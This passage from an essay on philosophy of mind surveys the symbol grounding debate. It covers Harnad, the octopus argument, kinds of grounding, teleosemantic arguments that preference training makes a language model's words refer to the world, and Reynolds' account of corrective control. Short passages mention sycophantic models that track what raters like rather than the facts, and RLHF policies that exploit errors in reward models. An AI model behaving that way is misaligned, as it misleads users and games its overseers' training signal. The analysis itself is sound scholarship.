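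Most words therefore need no direct link to the world. Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, estimates that about 1,000 words need one, because an analysis of dictionaries found that all the other words could be defined from a set of about that size.

Harnad's learner also depends on human feedback, since somebody has to tell it which animals are horses, but it is looking at a horse when someone corrects it. When a rater prefers one paragraph about horses to another, the language model has only the paragraphs and the score.

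Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned the worry into an argument about language models. (NLU is natural language understanding.) They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are whatever speakers use the expressions to get across:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs, each made up of an expression and an intent it can convey. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent. The intent behind "Open the window!" involves an actual window. A model that learns only from text is given many expressions without their intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn how to match them.

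They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and becomes good at predicting the replies, although it has never seen anything that the messages describe. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the castaways. Small talk goes well. Then she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it uses a reply that has worked before, "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help.

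As a prediction about performance, this has not held up. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models give sensible replies to such questions. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) therefore changes the story so that the castaways may never notice the octopus. Good replies still do not settle whether the octopus's advice is about sticks and bears or is a pattern of signals that only the castaway can connect with them.

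Bender and Koller's argument is also narrower than people often assume, because they use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings of text. A chatbot trained with RLHF does not fit that definition. To extend the argument to such a chatbot, they would have to show that raters' choices add no information about what the words refer to.

### Five kinds of grounding

People disagree partly because "grounding" has several senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five, which the table illustrates with the word "dog".

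| Sense | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word or internal state with the thing it is about | "Dog" picks out actual dogs, including the one asleep on the sofa |
| Sensorimotor | A concept with perception and movement in the same system | Thinking of a dog brings up the sound of barking and the motion of throwing a stick |
| Relational | A word with other words | "Dog" is related to "pet" and "furry", and a dog must be an animal |
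| Communicative | One speaker's use of a word with another's | "The dog got out." "Yours or your sister's?" "My sister's." |
| Epistemic | A word with stored information | A program looks up "dog" in a veterinary database and finds the normal body temperature |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the others connect one representation with another. If the word "dog" is linked to a mental image of a dog, we can still ask what makes the image an image of dogs. A database entry consists of more symbols. Two speakers can agree on which dog they mean only if their words already refer to something. (Words like "and" may be an exception, since their role in reasoning could be all there is to their meaning.)

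Harnad replies that this misdescribes the sensorimotor solution. He uses "grounding" to mean the ability to recognise and handle the things that words refer to. Someone who can find the dog, call it over and put a lead on it is dealing with the dog itself as well as with an image of it. Harnad seems right about what his proposal says. According to Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière do count direct contact between sensors and the world as a form of sensorimotor grounding in the published version of their paper, but still deny that reference requires it. The dispute is then about whether such contact is necessary, which depends partly on what it provides.

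### What a body supplies

A child who grows up with a dog learns things that a reader of books about dogs does not. She connects the concept of a dog with sensations, such as the smell of wet fur and the weight of a head on her lap. She also learns what her own actions do, for example that the dog chases a ball she throws and may snap if she pulls its tail. Psychologists disagree about how much it matters that learners make the movements themselves, as the attempts to repeat the kitten experiment showed.

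The child's mistakes also get corrected without anybody judging them. If she takes a fox for a dog and tries to stroke it, the fox runs away, even if her parents also thought it was a dog. Finally, she has something to lose, because a dog she misjudges may bite her. *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (Cojocariu, 2026) makes this point with a frog, which goes hungry if its visual system reacts to shadows as if they were flies.

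Not all of these benefits require a body. AlphaZero learned what its moves did and lost games when it misjudged them, and a program that runs its own code gets error messages whether or not anybody likes the code. Recordings can connect words with sights and sounds. Having something at stake is the hardest benefit to provide without a body, because losing a game doesn't harm a chess program in the way that hunger harms a frog.

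Stakes are central to the enactive view of the mind, which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They argued that an organism and the world that matters to it take shape together, through what the organism does. They rejected the idea that a mind's basic job is to build an internal picture of a world that is already fully specified. A standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Chemistry alone determines what sugar is, but sugar counts as food only for a creature that has to keep itself alive and can digest it.

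Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin take a more radical position. As Cojocariu describes their view, minds without language are directed at the world but have no content, meaning nothing that could be true or false. A cat stalking a mouse responds precisely to the mouse's position and speed without having to represent them as facts. Content appears only when organisms take part in the shared practices of a language.

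Cojocariu, a master's student in philosophy at the University of Bucharest, builds on this by arguing that a child who learns the word "cat" has usually met cats already. The child attaches the word to a familiarity gained by seeing, touching and caring about them. An account of how the word relates to the animal should therefore start from that familiarity rather than from the word. A language model has no such familiarity and learns only the public pattern of the word's use.

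The order of events is plausible for children's first words, though it fits "uranium" and "Tuesday" less well. A bigger difficulty is Cojocariu's conclusion that no test in language could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently powerful mastery of words. If that is true, nothing a chatbot writes could count against the view, so the case for it has to come from animals and infants. Hutto and Myin's position also gives only limited support to the idea that a body is what language models lack. On their account, a body and a life without language give a cat no thoughts that could be true or false, because organisms gain such thoughts by joining a community of speakers. A defender of language models would dispute that only organisms can join.

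### Whether reference needs a body

People often refer to things they have never perceived. Hardly anyone who talks about enriched uranium has been near it, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that what these people say is still about uranium. Rhee gives Napoleon and electrons as further examples, and describes two arguments that extend the point to language models. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the text a model learns from is more than strings of letters, because people have already used those words to refer to things. Koch argues that a model can inherit a name's reference through a chain of earlier uses, as a pupil can learn the name "Napoleon" from a teacher who never met him.

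Adding a body does not automatically improve a language model's grounding. SayCan, a 2022 robot system from Google, used a language model to break an instruction into simple actions, which a separate controller carried out. The language model received no training on whether the robot succeeded. It would stay the same however many sponges the robot fetched, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot added nothing to what the model's words referred to. They are similarly doubtful about CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP has some sensorimotor grounding, because it links "dog" to pictures of dogs, but its training rewarded only correct matches.

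Coelho Mollo and Millière think a body can contribute when training depends on what the body does. RT-2, a later robot model, learned to turn camera images and instructions directly into movements that achieved a goal. If an internal state that tracks a cup's position helps the robot pick up the cup, training tends to preserve that state. In a 2026 post on the same problem, they add that newer robot models also receive information about the robot's own position and movements. More generally, they think a state is about whatever training selected it to track, so a body matters only if it affects that selection.

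The sensorigraph thought experiment distinguishes having sensorimotor links from acting. A sensorigraph is an imagined device that records everything a person sees, hears and feels, along with every movement they make. Developers train a model on recordings from millions of people, and its only task is to predict what comes next. It learns that a tug on the hand follows the sight of a dog running to the end of its lead. The model would have far richer links between "dog" and the senses than any model trained on text, but it would have learned them without taking any action itself.

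If this model's word "dog" refers to dogs, then reference does not require acting. If it doesn't, then rich links to perception and movement are not enough for reference, and the missing part must come from acting or from having something at stake. People who say that language models lack "embodiment" often fail to distinguish between these links, acting, and having something at stake.

Anyone who accepts that the sensorigraph model refers to dogs also has to explain why a model trained on text could not. Text also records what people have sensed and done, though in much less detail. One possible answer is that a recording preserves some of the shape of what it records, whereas the word "dog" looks and sounds nothing like a dog. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that images give more direct access to properties such as shape. But then the two models would differ in how direct their access is,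 and a photograph of a dog does not obviously refer to dogs more than the word does.

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), originally a lecture to the American Philosophical Association, David Chalmers considers the old idea that there can be no thought without the senses. Aquinas, for example, held that nothing is in the intellect that was not first in the senses. More precisely, the idea is that, necessarily, anything that thinks has or once had the capacity to sense. Thinking here requires only the ability to judge that something is so.

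A single possible exception would refute a claim that strong. Chalmers argues that there could be "pure thinkers", which think but have never been able to sense. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna similarly imagined a person who comes into existence floating in empty air, with no sensations, and still knows that they exist. A pure thinker might also be able to think about arithmetic, since proving that there is no largest prime number doesn't seem to require having seen or touched anything.

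Chalmers also argues that a thinker without senses would be significantly limited in what it could think about. He does not claim that language models think, but his argument removes one reason for denying it, the premise that thought always requires sensing. It leaves open whether a model without senses could think about dogs, which are a very different subject from arithmetic.

The best reply to the case for reference without a body comes from Harnad's 2023 comments on Coelho Mollo and Millière, though he does not discuss Chalmers there. Harnad accepts that people learn most words through other words, but insists that the learner must ground some of them directly, or the definitions will be circular. According to Harnad, people who have been blind from birth can learn a great deal about colour from sighted people because they understand enough of the words through what they have touched,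 heard and done. Similarly, a pupil who reads that uranium is a heavy metal has already lifted heavy things and handled metal, whereas a text-only model has no directly grounded words to start from.

Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a model differs substantially from animals because it depends completely on people's contact with the world, but they deny that this prevents its words from referring to things. The main question is whether the chain from a word to the world has to end in the learner's own experience or can end in somebody else's.

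Harnad's reply is more convincing about understanding than about reference. He asks what it would take for words to mean something *to* the model, and they do seem unlikely to have meaning for a system that has never perceived or handled anything. But people can refer to things they know very little about. Someone who can't tell uranium from lead can still ask a question about uranium and get an answer about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière set understanding aside and ask only whether a model's internal states are about things in the world, so both sides could be largely right.

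### Which kinds preference training could change

To see what preference training might add, suppose the castaway's telegraph has an extra key. Whenever the octopus sends two replies, the castaway presses the key to show which one she prefers, and the octopus adjusts.

The key doesn't let the octopus see or feel a coconut, so it cannot create sensorimotor grounding. At most, it could teach the octopus to describe coconuts more as people do. Only measurement can show how far real preference training affects the known gaps in models' knowledge of such concepts. In a model that also processes images, comparisons of its descriptions might strengthen links between words and pictures, but they would not supply the pictures.

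Relational grounding can change because the castaway's choices affect which words the octopus puts together. Communicative grounding can change too. If she rewards replies that ask which rope she means, or that use "catapult" the way she does, they will misunderstand each other less often. Epistemic grounding could also improve if the octopus had a manual and she preferred replies that agreed with it, although the key would add no information to the manual.

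Referential grounding is the disputed case. If the castaway judges replies only by how they sound, the octopus learns about her taste from her choices. If she compares them with what she knows about coconuts, or builds the catapult before she presses the key, her choices also depend on coconuts and ropes. Whether that connection could make the octopus's word "coconut" refer to coconuts, even though the octopus has still never seen one, depends on what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another.

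## The argument that preference training makes a model's words refer to the world

Teleosemantics is the theory that an internal state represents whatever evolution or learning selected it to carry information about. Philosophers developed the theory for animals, and Coelho Mollo and Millière apply it to language models. If they are right, the castaway's extra key could connect the octopus's word "coconut" with coconuts.

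### Why a frog can be wrong about a fly

Carrying information is too common to explain representation on its own. Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause it, and tree rings carry information about the tree's age. A theory of representation also has to explain how thoughts and sentences can be false, which smoke never is, even when it comes from a stage machine rather than a fire.

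Teleosemantics treats representing as a function, in the sense that pumping blood is the function of the heart. A heart also makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function, because pumping kept past animals alive and so explains why animals still have hearts. A heart that stops pumping still has this function but fails to perform it. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Evolution favoured these neurons because they responded to edges, so they misrepresent the scene if they fire when there is no edge.

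The standard example is a frog that snaps its tongue at small dark things flying past. It will snap at a pellet as readily as at a fly, so listing everything that triggers a snap is not enough to show what its visual system represents. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in asking why frogs still have this habit. The small dark things that past frogs swallowed were mostly flies, which fed them. Swallowing small dark things that weren't food would not have kept any frog alive. Success therefore means catching flies, or at least food, and a frog that catches a pellet has made a mistake.

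The frog test is to find the feature of past successes that explains why a habit survived. It also applies to learning, since Shea names feedback as one of the processes that can preserve a habit, along with natural selection and the survival of an individual animal. Training strengthens some of a language model's habits and weakens others, even though the model did not evolve by natural selection and does not have to keep itself alive.

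A state can pass the test even if it is wrong most of the time. A rabbit that bolts at every rustle is usually wrong about the fox, but a false alarm does it far less harm than a missed fox would. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same point about prey animals in general. A model that often makes things up could therefore still have states that are about the world.

### The argument in steps

The version of the paper that Coelho Mollo and Millière published in February 2026 sets two conditions for reference, one about information and one about selection. With the role of human feedback filled in, the argument runs:

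1. An internal state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information.
2. Text carries information about the world, because the people who write it live in the world and describe it. A model trained on text can therefore have states that carry this information.
3. In preference training, raters reward true answers over false ones.
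4. Some of the model's states help it produce true answers because they carry information about the world, so preference training keeps them for carrying it.
5. Those states therefore refer to things in the world, and so do the words they help to produce.

Suppose a rater compares two answers, one naming Canberra as the capital of Australia and the other naming Sydney, and picks the first because the rater knows it is correct. Training then strengthens whatever led the model to write "Canberra". If that was a state that carries information about which city is Australia's capital, the state has survived because it carries that information. When the state later contributes to a wrong answer, it is failing at its function, as the frog's fly-detecting state does when the frog snaps at a pellet.

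The second step needs only indirect links between text and the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that even the form of language reflects what it describes. For example, "Veni, vidi, vici" lists Caesar's actions in the order he performed them. Patterns in text also reflect relations between things. Williams describes an experiment in which Abdou and colleagues (2021) gave language models colour words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive". The similarities between the models' internal states matched those between the colours modestly, but more closely than chance would explain.

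Human feedback comes in at the third step, and Coelho Mollo and Millière have changed their account of what it does. In their 2023 preprint, they discussed only RLHF. They noted that developers ask raters to reward honesty, and concluded that training gives the model "the ultimate function of producing factually correct statements". A 2025 revision extends the argument to DPO and assigns the function to particular internal states. In a post about the published paper, they call the argument from fine-tuning their "most straightforward" and again describe fine-tuning as selecting internal states.

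This change matters because a function of the whole model would not determine what any part of it represents. A weather station exists to produce accurate forecasts, but we can't infer from that whether a particular dial measures pressure or humidity. We would have to know what the dial responds to and why the designers put it there. The later version therefore requires evidence about individual states, which is harder to get, but it suits a theory of reference better.

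The revision also argues that the other usual aims of preference training involve the world. Whether an answer is helpful depends on whether it helps the user, and whether it is harmful depends on what happens when someone acts on it. This is true of the aims, but raters usually judge an answer before anyone acts on it, so its actual effects rarely influence the reward. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat factual accuracy as the clearest case, and add that the argument applies at least to subjects where the training emphasised accuracy.

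### If Poland moved its capital

Williams reaches a similar conclusion from a different theory, on which internal states can represent things the way a map does. The dots on a map represent towns partly because the distances between the dots match the distances between the towns. But such matches are easy to find. Activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the arrangement of asteroids in a distant galaxy. It does not represent the asteroids, because the match has nothing to do with the frog's success. For a match to count as representation, the system has to use it, and the system's success has to depend on how good the match is.

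We therefore need to know what counts as success for a language model. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that the news spreads slowly. For a while, most people still end the sentence "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", and so does a language model that nobody has retrained. "Warsaw" is still a correct prediction of what people write, but it is now the wrong answer to a question about Poland.

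The standard for a model depends on how it was trained, for the same reason that the frog's success depends on what its ancestors ate. Pretraining trains a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, even if it is false. In RLHF, raters mark down a false answer because it is false, so the truth of the model's answers helps explain the habits it learns. After the move, writing "Warsaw" would therefore still count as a success for a model with only pretraining, but as a failure for one trained with RLHF.

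The example depends on when the raters made their choices. They chose while Warsaw was the capital, and their beliefs matched the facts. If they had chosen in the weeks after the move, most would not have heard the news and would have rewarded "Warsaw".

### An experiment on the model's map

Training a model with RLHF gives us a reason to expect it to have internal states that track real capitals, but it might lack them. It could answer "Warsaw" just because that word often appears near "Poland". A model with only pretraining could also use real geography to predict text. To imitate somebody who is bad at geography, for example, it might first work out the true capital and then change the answer.

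Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. It needs countries whose capital is not the city that people mention most often with them. Likely examples are Australia, which people may well mention more often with Sydney than with Canberra, and Nigeria, which they may mention more often with Lagos than with Abuja. Researchers would look for a layer of the network where the arrangement of countries and cities resembles both the real pairs and the pairs that are common in text. They would then adjust the arrangement in two ways:

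- In one version, they would make it match the real capitals more closely.
- In the other, they would make it match the common word pairs more closely.

If the first adjustment improved the model's performance more than the second, the model would be relying on its match with real geography. Researchers should measure performance in a way that suits the model's training, by checking how well it predicts text if it has only been pretrained, or whether its answers are true if it was trained with RLHF.

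Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that some models answer questions about capitals by adding a list of numbers to an internal state. When they added the numbers that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" to the state for "China", the model's output moved towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so it captured only part of the process. The result shows that the relation between the two states affects the output, but that relation could be "is the capital of" or "often appears with".

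Chen and colleagues (2023) came closer to the proposed test. They found directions in two models' internal states that corresponded to latitude and longitude. When they pushed the state for a city away from its true location, the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the state towards the true location helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already doing nearly as well as they could.

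The models therefore seem to use something like a map. But, as Williams notes, neither model had gone through RLHF, and the researchers measured true answers when they should have measured probable ones. They also did not compare the effect with the effect of disturbing the match with word statistics. Running the full experiment on one model before and after preference training would help test Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument. If feedback selects for states that track the world, the model might rely more on real geography after training. Even then, the experiment would show only what the model uses, and the argument also requires a claim about why training kept it.

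### Whether history and text are enough

The first step of the argument depends on teleosemantics, which not all philosophers accept. A common objection uses Swampman, whom the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and happens to rearrange its molecules into an exact copy of a living person. Swampman talks and behaves just like the original, but he has no history of evolution or learning, so teleosemantics implies that his states represent nothing, at least at first. By the same reasoning, a file of random numbers that happened to match a chatbot's parameters would give the same answers as the chatbot, but its words would not refer to anything.

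Many people find this hard to believe, but it is a cost of the theory in general and not a special problem for language models. Anyone who rejects teleosemantics because of Swampman needs another account of how a frog can be wrong about a pellet. (The copies of a model that developers run on many computers are not like Swampman, because they come from the trained original and share its history.)

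Williams raises a different worry about the second step but doesn't try to settle it. People often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary, so the word "coconut" in a message is poor evidence that a coconut is nearby. But text can still carry information about coconuts in general, such as that they grow on palms and have hard shells, because people who had handled coconuts wrote much of it. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider finding links like this between text and the world the easiest part of their task, and this seems right. It is harder to show that training selected a state in the model because it carries this information.

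### Whether the rater's contact with the world counts

Cojocariu argues that a model's selection history "borrows its world-connection from human raters". Teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that had no language and survived by feeding and fleeing. A frog that misjudges a fly misses a meal, regardless of what anyone thinks of its judgement. Training, by contrast, rewards a language model for producing language that people find adequate. The raters have encountered cats and fires, but on this view the model inherits only a distant connection to them, too weak for the theory to apply.

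Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that people also rely on others for what "uranium" refers to. The same goes for "democracy" and "university", which we learn mostly from other people's practices and hardly at all by inspecting objects. On this view, a model's dependence on raters explains how its states came to have their meaning, but doesn't settle whether they now have meaning without anyone interpreting them.

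The reply rebuts the claim that borrowed reference is not reference, but it is a weaker answer to Harnad's point that people, unlike models, do not borrow the reference of every word they use.

Dog breeding provides another reply to Cojocariu. Pointers freeze when they smell a game bird, partly because breeders kept the dogs that pointed well. Pointing didn't feed the dogs, and people decided which of them had puppies. Yet a pointer that freezes in front of an empty bush has made a mistake about a bird, not about the breeder. Selection by a human judge can therefore give an animal's states a function that concerns the world.

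The dog in the example, however, smells the birds itself, and the breeder can walk up to the bush and see whether anything flies out. A language model has no such direct contact with the things it describes, and its raters often can't check whether what it says is true. Cojocariu is therefore right that the model's connection to the world depends on the raters, but it doesn't follow that the model has no connection. The strength of the connection depends on how far the raters' choices respond to the facts.

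### Whether fine-tuning changes enough

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod (2024) treats fine-tuning as too minor a part of training to determine whether a model's words refer to the world. This seems plausible, because RLHF uses far less data than pretraining and its KL penalty limits how much the model changes.

But a function depends on what selection favoured, and a small change can add one. Feathers probably kept animals warm, or helped them attract mates, before any animal flew. Once feathers also helped animals fly, selection could give existing feathers that further function. Similarly, preference training could give a new function to states that pretraining had already produced.

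This reply covers only the states that feedback helped to preserve. Suppose a model has a state for an obscure river that never came up in the raters' comparisons. If preference training neither strengthened that state nor protected it from being weakened, then only text prediction shaped it. Perhaps preference training also strengthens a general tendency to use the model's information for true statements rather than for fiction or common mistakes. The river state might then survive as part of that tendency, but this is a guess about how the network works and would need to be tested.

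Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, as a fallback, that pretraining may sometimes select for internal states about the world without help from raters. There are far more descriptions than situations, so a model that tracks the situation can predict many different sentences more efficiently than one that memorises them all.

Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves from written records of the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but researchers found internal states that corresponded to whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When they changed one of these states as if a piece had been flipped, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Such states help with prediction because they correspond to the board's layout, so by the frog test they could have the function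 of tracking it.

Othello has a small board and strict rules, unlike ordinary conversation, and Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that pretraining may connect a model's words to the world in limited areas. In the 2023 preprint, they gave more weight to another possibility, that a model acquires temporary functions from examples in its prompt. The more pretraining can connect words to the world by itself, the less Grindrod's objection threatens the claim that models refer. Human feedback would also matter less, because it would strengthen a connection that already existed.

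### Whether the model represents only appropriate language

Ruyant argued in 2026 that language models represent appropriate language rather than the world. In the example of the capitals, this means raters taught the model that "Canberra" is a suitable thing to write after a question about Australia's capital. Every rewarded answer was suitable in some way, so suitability seems to explain all the rewards without any mention of Australia.

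In the frog test, every fly that fed a frog was also small and dark, but those features did not explain why catching it helped. Similarly, "Canberra" was a suitable answer because it was true. If Australia had put its capital in Melbourne, raters who knew this would have preferred "Melbourne". Williams makes the related argument that RLHF selects against unsuitable answers because of what they mean, including whether they are true.

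Ruyant's view fits other parts of a chatbot's behaviour better. When a user mentions a bereavement and the model writes that it is sorry, raters prefer this reply because it is polite, whether or not the model feels sorrow. Many comparisons involve both manners and facts about the world. A rater might prefer one answer about Canberra because it is friendlier, and that choice would not select for accuracy about Australia.

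### Truth or what raters believe

Even raters who care about accuracy can only reward an answer based on whether they believe it is true. Training might therefore select for states that track what raters believe, in which case the third step of the argument would fail.

If all the raters believe that whisky helps people sleep, training strengthens the states behind answers that recommend it. Applying the frog test means identifying what explains the reward, and here it is the raters' shared belief. The truth of the advice can't explain it, because the advice is false, and the raters would have made the same choices if it had been true. A model that recommends whisky is therefore doing what its training selected it to do, so teleosemantics cannot count the recommendation as the model's error. Similarly, a frog that snapped at a pellet would not be making an error if pellets had nourished frogs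 as well as flies did.

Now suppose that the raters check reliable medical sources, find that alcohol disturbs sleep and mark the recommendation down. The facts about whisky now affect the ratings, because if whisky had helped, researchers would probably have discovered this, the sources would have reported it and the raters would have made the opposite choice.

An invented example shows how much checking sources can change which answers raters approve. Raters judge answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, and from memory they are wrong about ten. The sources correct nine of these mistakes but repeat the tenth. The table shows how many answers the raters would approve if a model followed the facts, the raters' memory or the sources.

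| What the model's answers follow | Raters rely on memory | Raters check sources |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | 90 | 99 |
| What raters believe from memory | 100 | 91 |
| What the sources report | 91 | 100 |

When raters rely on memory, a model that shares their mistakes does better than one that gets everything right. The accurate model does better, by 99 to 91, if raters check the facts. Checking therefore makes it much more plausible that training selects for states that track the world.

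But however carefully the raters check, they will approve the sources' answer on the one question where the sources are wrong. A model that follows the sources therefore still gets one more approval than a model that follows the facts. The analogy with the frog fails here because a fly feeds the frog whether or not anybody believes it is a fly, while preference training rewards an answer only if it is judged favourably.

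A defender of the argument can ask why the raters used those sources. If the developers chose them for their record of being right, and would drop them if they proved unreliable, then truth helps to explain which judgements the model learned from. The breeder's judgement connects the dogs with birds in the same way, because the breeder looks in the bush. The defence depends on this checking. If the sources merely copy one another, or the developers never find out which were wrong, truth again does not help to explain which judgements the model learned from.

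Coelho Mollo and Millière say little about this kind of problem. In a note, they call traditional worries about whether a theory can give a state one definite content misguided once we treat theories of representation as scientific explanations. That is reasonable when the question is whether the frog's state represents flies or food, because snapping at the pellet is a mistake on either reading. The choice between truth and raters' beliefs is different, because it determines whether a mistake that all the raters share counts as a mistake by the model.

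However, the whisky example gives less reason to doubt that the model's words refer to the world than to doubt that its answers are true. People who are wrong about how whisky affects sleep still have beliefs about whisky. They also know that it contains alcohol and that distillers make it from grain, and they reward answers that fit these facts because whisky really has these properties. If the model uses one internal state whenever whisky comes up, training may have kept that state because it carries information about whisky. The state would then still be about whisky when it contributed to the bad advice, even though training never selected for a correct answer to that question.

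Sometimes the facts that a description is about don't explain why raters reward it. Suppose that raters who believe in astrology reward descriptions of Scorpios as secretive. They do so because of the conventions of astrology, not because of the personalities of people born in early November. If training preserved a state in the model because it produced such descriptions, that state would track what astrologers say about Scorpios rather than what Scorpios are like.

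In RLHF, the policy learns from a reward model's predictions of raters' judgements rather than from the judgements themselves. Bai and colleagues found that long training can exploit errors in these predictions. Training at that stage may therefore strengthen some of the policy's states because of quirks in the reward model, which are about neither the world nor the raters' beliefs. DPO avoids this problem because it uses the raters' choices directly. Neither method helps if the raters are misled, as the readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment were.

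The argument is fairly convincing for subjects on which raters' choices depend on the facts, such as capitals, which many raters know and the rest can look up. It is much weaker for advice that raters judge by how plausible it sounds, though many of the words in that advice could still refer to the world because of training on other answers. Nobody has shown in detail that a chatbot has a particular state that preference training kept because it tracks a particular fact. The case for the fourth step is therefore mostly an inference from how the training works, with some support from experiments on what models use.

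### Reference without understanding or interaction

If the argument succeeds, it shows that some of a model's states and words are about things in the world, but, as Coelho Mollo and Millière insist, not that the model understands them. Neurons that detect edges represent edges without understanding them, and a model's state could represent whisky in the same limited way. The state might not even match the human concept. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may divide up the world differently from people because such different pressures shaped them. For instance, a model might have a state for drinks that raters approve of at bedtime, which would cover camomile tea and perhaps whisky.

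A comment on the post shows that reference may require very little. Wojciech Kryszak asks how a language model differs from a simple automatic controller, whose engineers also adjust its internal states until it behaves successfully. A teleosemanticist could accept that a thermostat's internal temperature reading represents the room's temperature, because the engineers put it there to carry that information. People who find this absurd will want a stricter theory, but it is less surprising if representation doesn't require a mind, as Coelho Mollo and Millière hold.

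Reference also doesn't require interaction. The argument applies to DPO on answers that other models wrote, as long as the raters' choices depended on the facts, even though the model never acts during training. Conversely, the advertising system acts and learns from real visitors, but its training may select only for states that predict clicks. By the frog test, the sleep assistant's word "sleep" could refer to sleep because its raters knew something about the subject, even if how anyone slept never affected its training.

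## What preference training changes in a model's knowledge of the world

Even if a model's words refer to the world, the model may have no way to correct its mistakes. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) does not dispute the arguments about reference, but asks how a new mistake would be discovered and what would correct it, which those arguments leave open.

### Inherited and live correction

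Suppose two reports state that a sample contains 3.2 milligrams of lead. One comes from a calibrated laboratory instrument. A language model wrote the other because numbers of that size are common in such reports. The two statements mean the same thing, but if the sample had contained 5 milligrams, only the instrument's report would have been different. Reynolds calls an output answerable to the facts to the extent that a mismatch with them can affect what a system produces, accepts or withdraws. The system includes the model and any records, tools and reviewers in use.

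Corrective control is more demanding, because the system must be able to detect and repair a new mismatch. Reynolds lists five requirements, which the advice to drink whisky can illustrate:

1. The user's bad night has to reach the system, perhaps through a message or a wristband.
2. The system has to register that the bad night conflicts with the advice.
3. The check must not simply repeat the original mistake, as it might if the same model were its own judge.
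4. The mismatch has to be specific enough to point to the whisky and not to a noisy neighbour.
5. The advice has to improve as a result, and soon enough to matter.

All five have to work together. If a monitor correctly warns that a thermometer has drifted but everyone ignores the warning, the thermometer stays wrong.

A model can also benefit from corrections that other people made before or during its training. A model trained on last year's railway timetables inherits the railway's corrections to them. But it can't learn that today's 8:15 is cancelled without a live source, such as the departures page. Reynolds adds that human text does not always pass on useful corrections. Propagandists, for example, may revise their work to persuade an audience rather than to match the facts.

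Preference training adds another round of correction, and its value depends on what the raters respond to. Reynolds predicts that it will improve a model's conversational fit before it makes the model more answerable to the facts, and that accuracy will improve mainly where raters have evidence about the facts. A sycophantic model has correctly learned that raters like agreement, but it tracks what they like instead of the facts.

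Reynolds has not tested this prediction on real models and already knew some of the evidence on sycophancy. Agreement with earlier measurements therefore supports it less than passing a test with predictions fixed in advance would. The prediction is still useful for ordering the evidence, starting with tasks where raters could easily check the answer.

### When raters could see the source

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, the base model it came from. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Reynolds would expect this improvement, because a rater can catch such inventions by reading the prompt.

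InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. This result fits the prediction less well because the questions come without a source, although raters may have recognised similar misconceptions during training. When the prompt included an instruction to answer "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at avoiding confident falsehoods, so part of its advantage may come from declining to answer.

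Accuracy improved even though Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in training and asked raters to prioritise truthfulness only in the final evaluation. But they also trained InstructGPT on demonstrations written by people, so comparing it with GPT-3 does not isolate the effect of preference training.

### Where the facts are stored

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for internal differences between base Llama and Mistral models and versions that had been trained further. Each model judged the truth of paired statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The researchers copied internal states, one at a time, from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, and recorded which copies pushed the model's verdict towards "true".

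The effective locations were nearly the same before and after the further training. In the Llama models, the maps of these locations before and after training had a correlation of at least 0.98 on every set of statements. States copied from the base model usually worked in the later model, but states copied from the later model often failed in the base model. The further training apparently kept the old representations of facts and added some new ones.

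Du and colleagues also found a direction in each model's internal states that separated true statements from false ones. A classifier built from the base Llama model's direction worked almost as well on the final model as one built from the final model's own direction, and better on some sets of statements. The direction associated with refusing a request had changed much more. The final model refused every harmless request in the test when its own refusal direction was added, but only 8% when the base model's was added.

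These comparisons cover all the further training, not just preference training, and the statements were very simple. But if all the stages together barely changed the stored facts, preference training probably didn't change them much either, unless another stage undid its effects. Preference training is more likely to change how a model uses its information.

### Claims that stop following the facts

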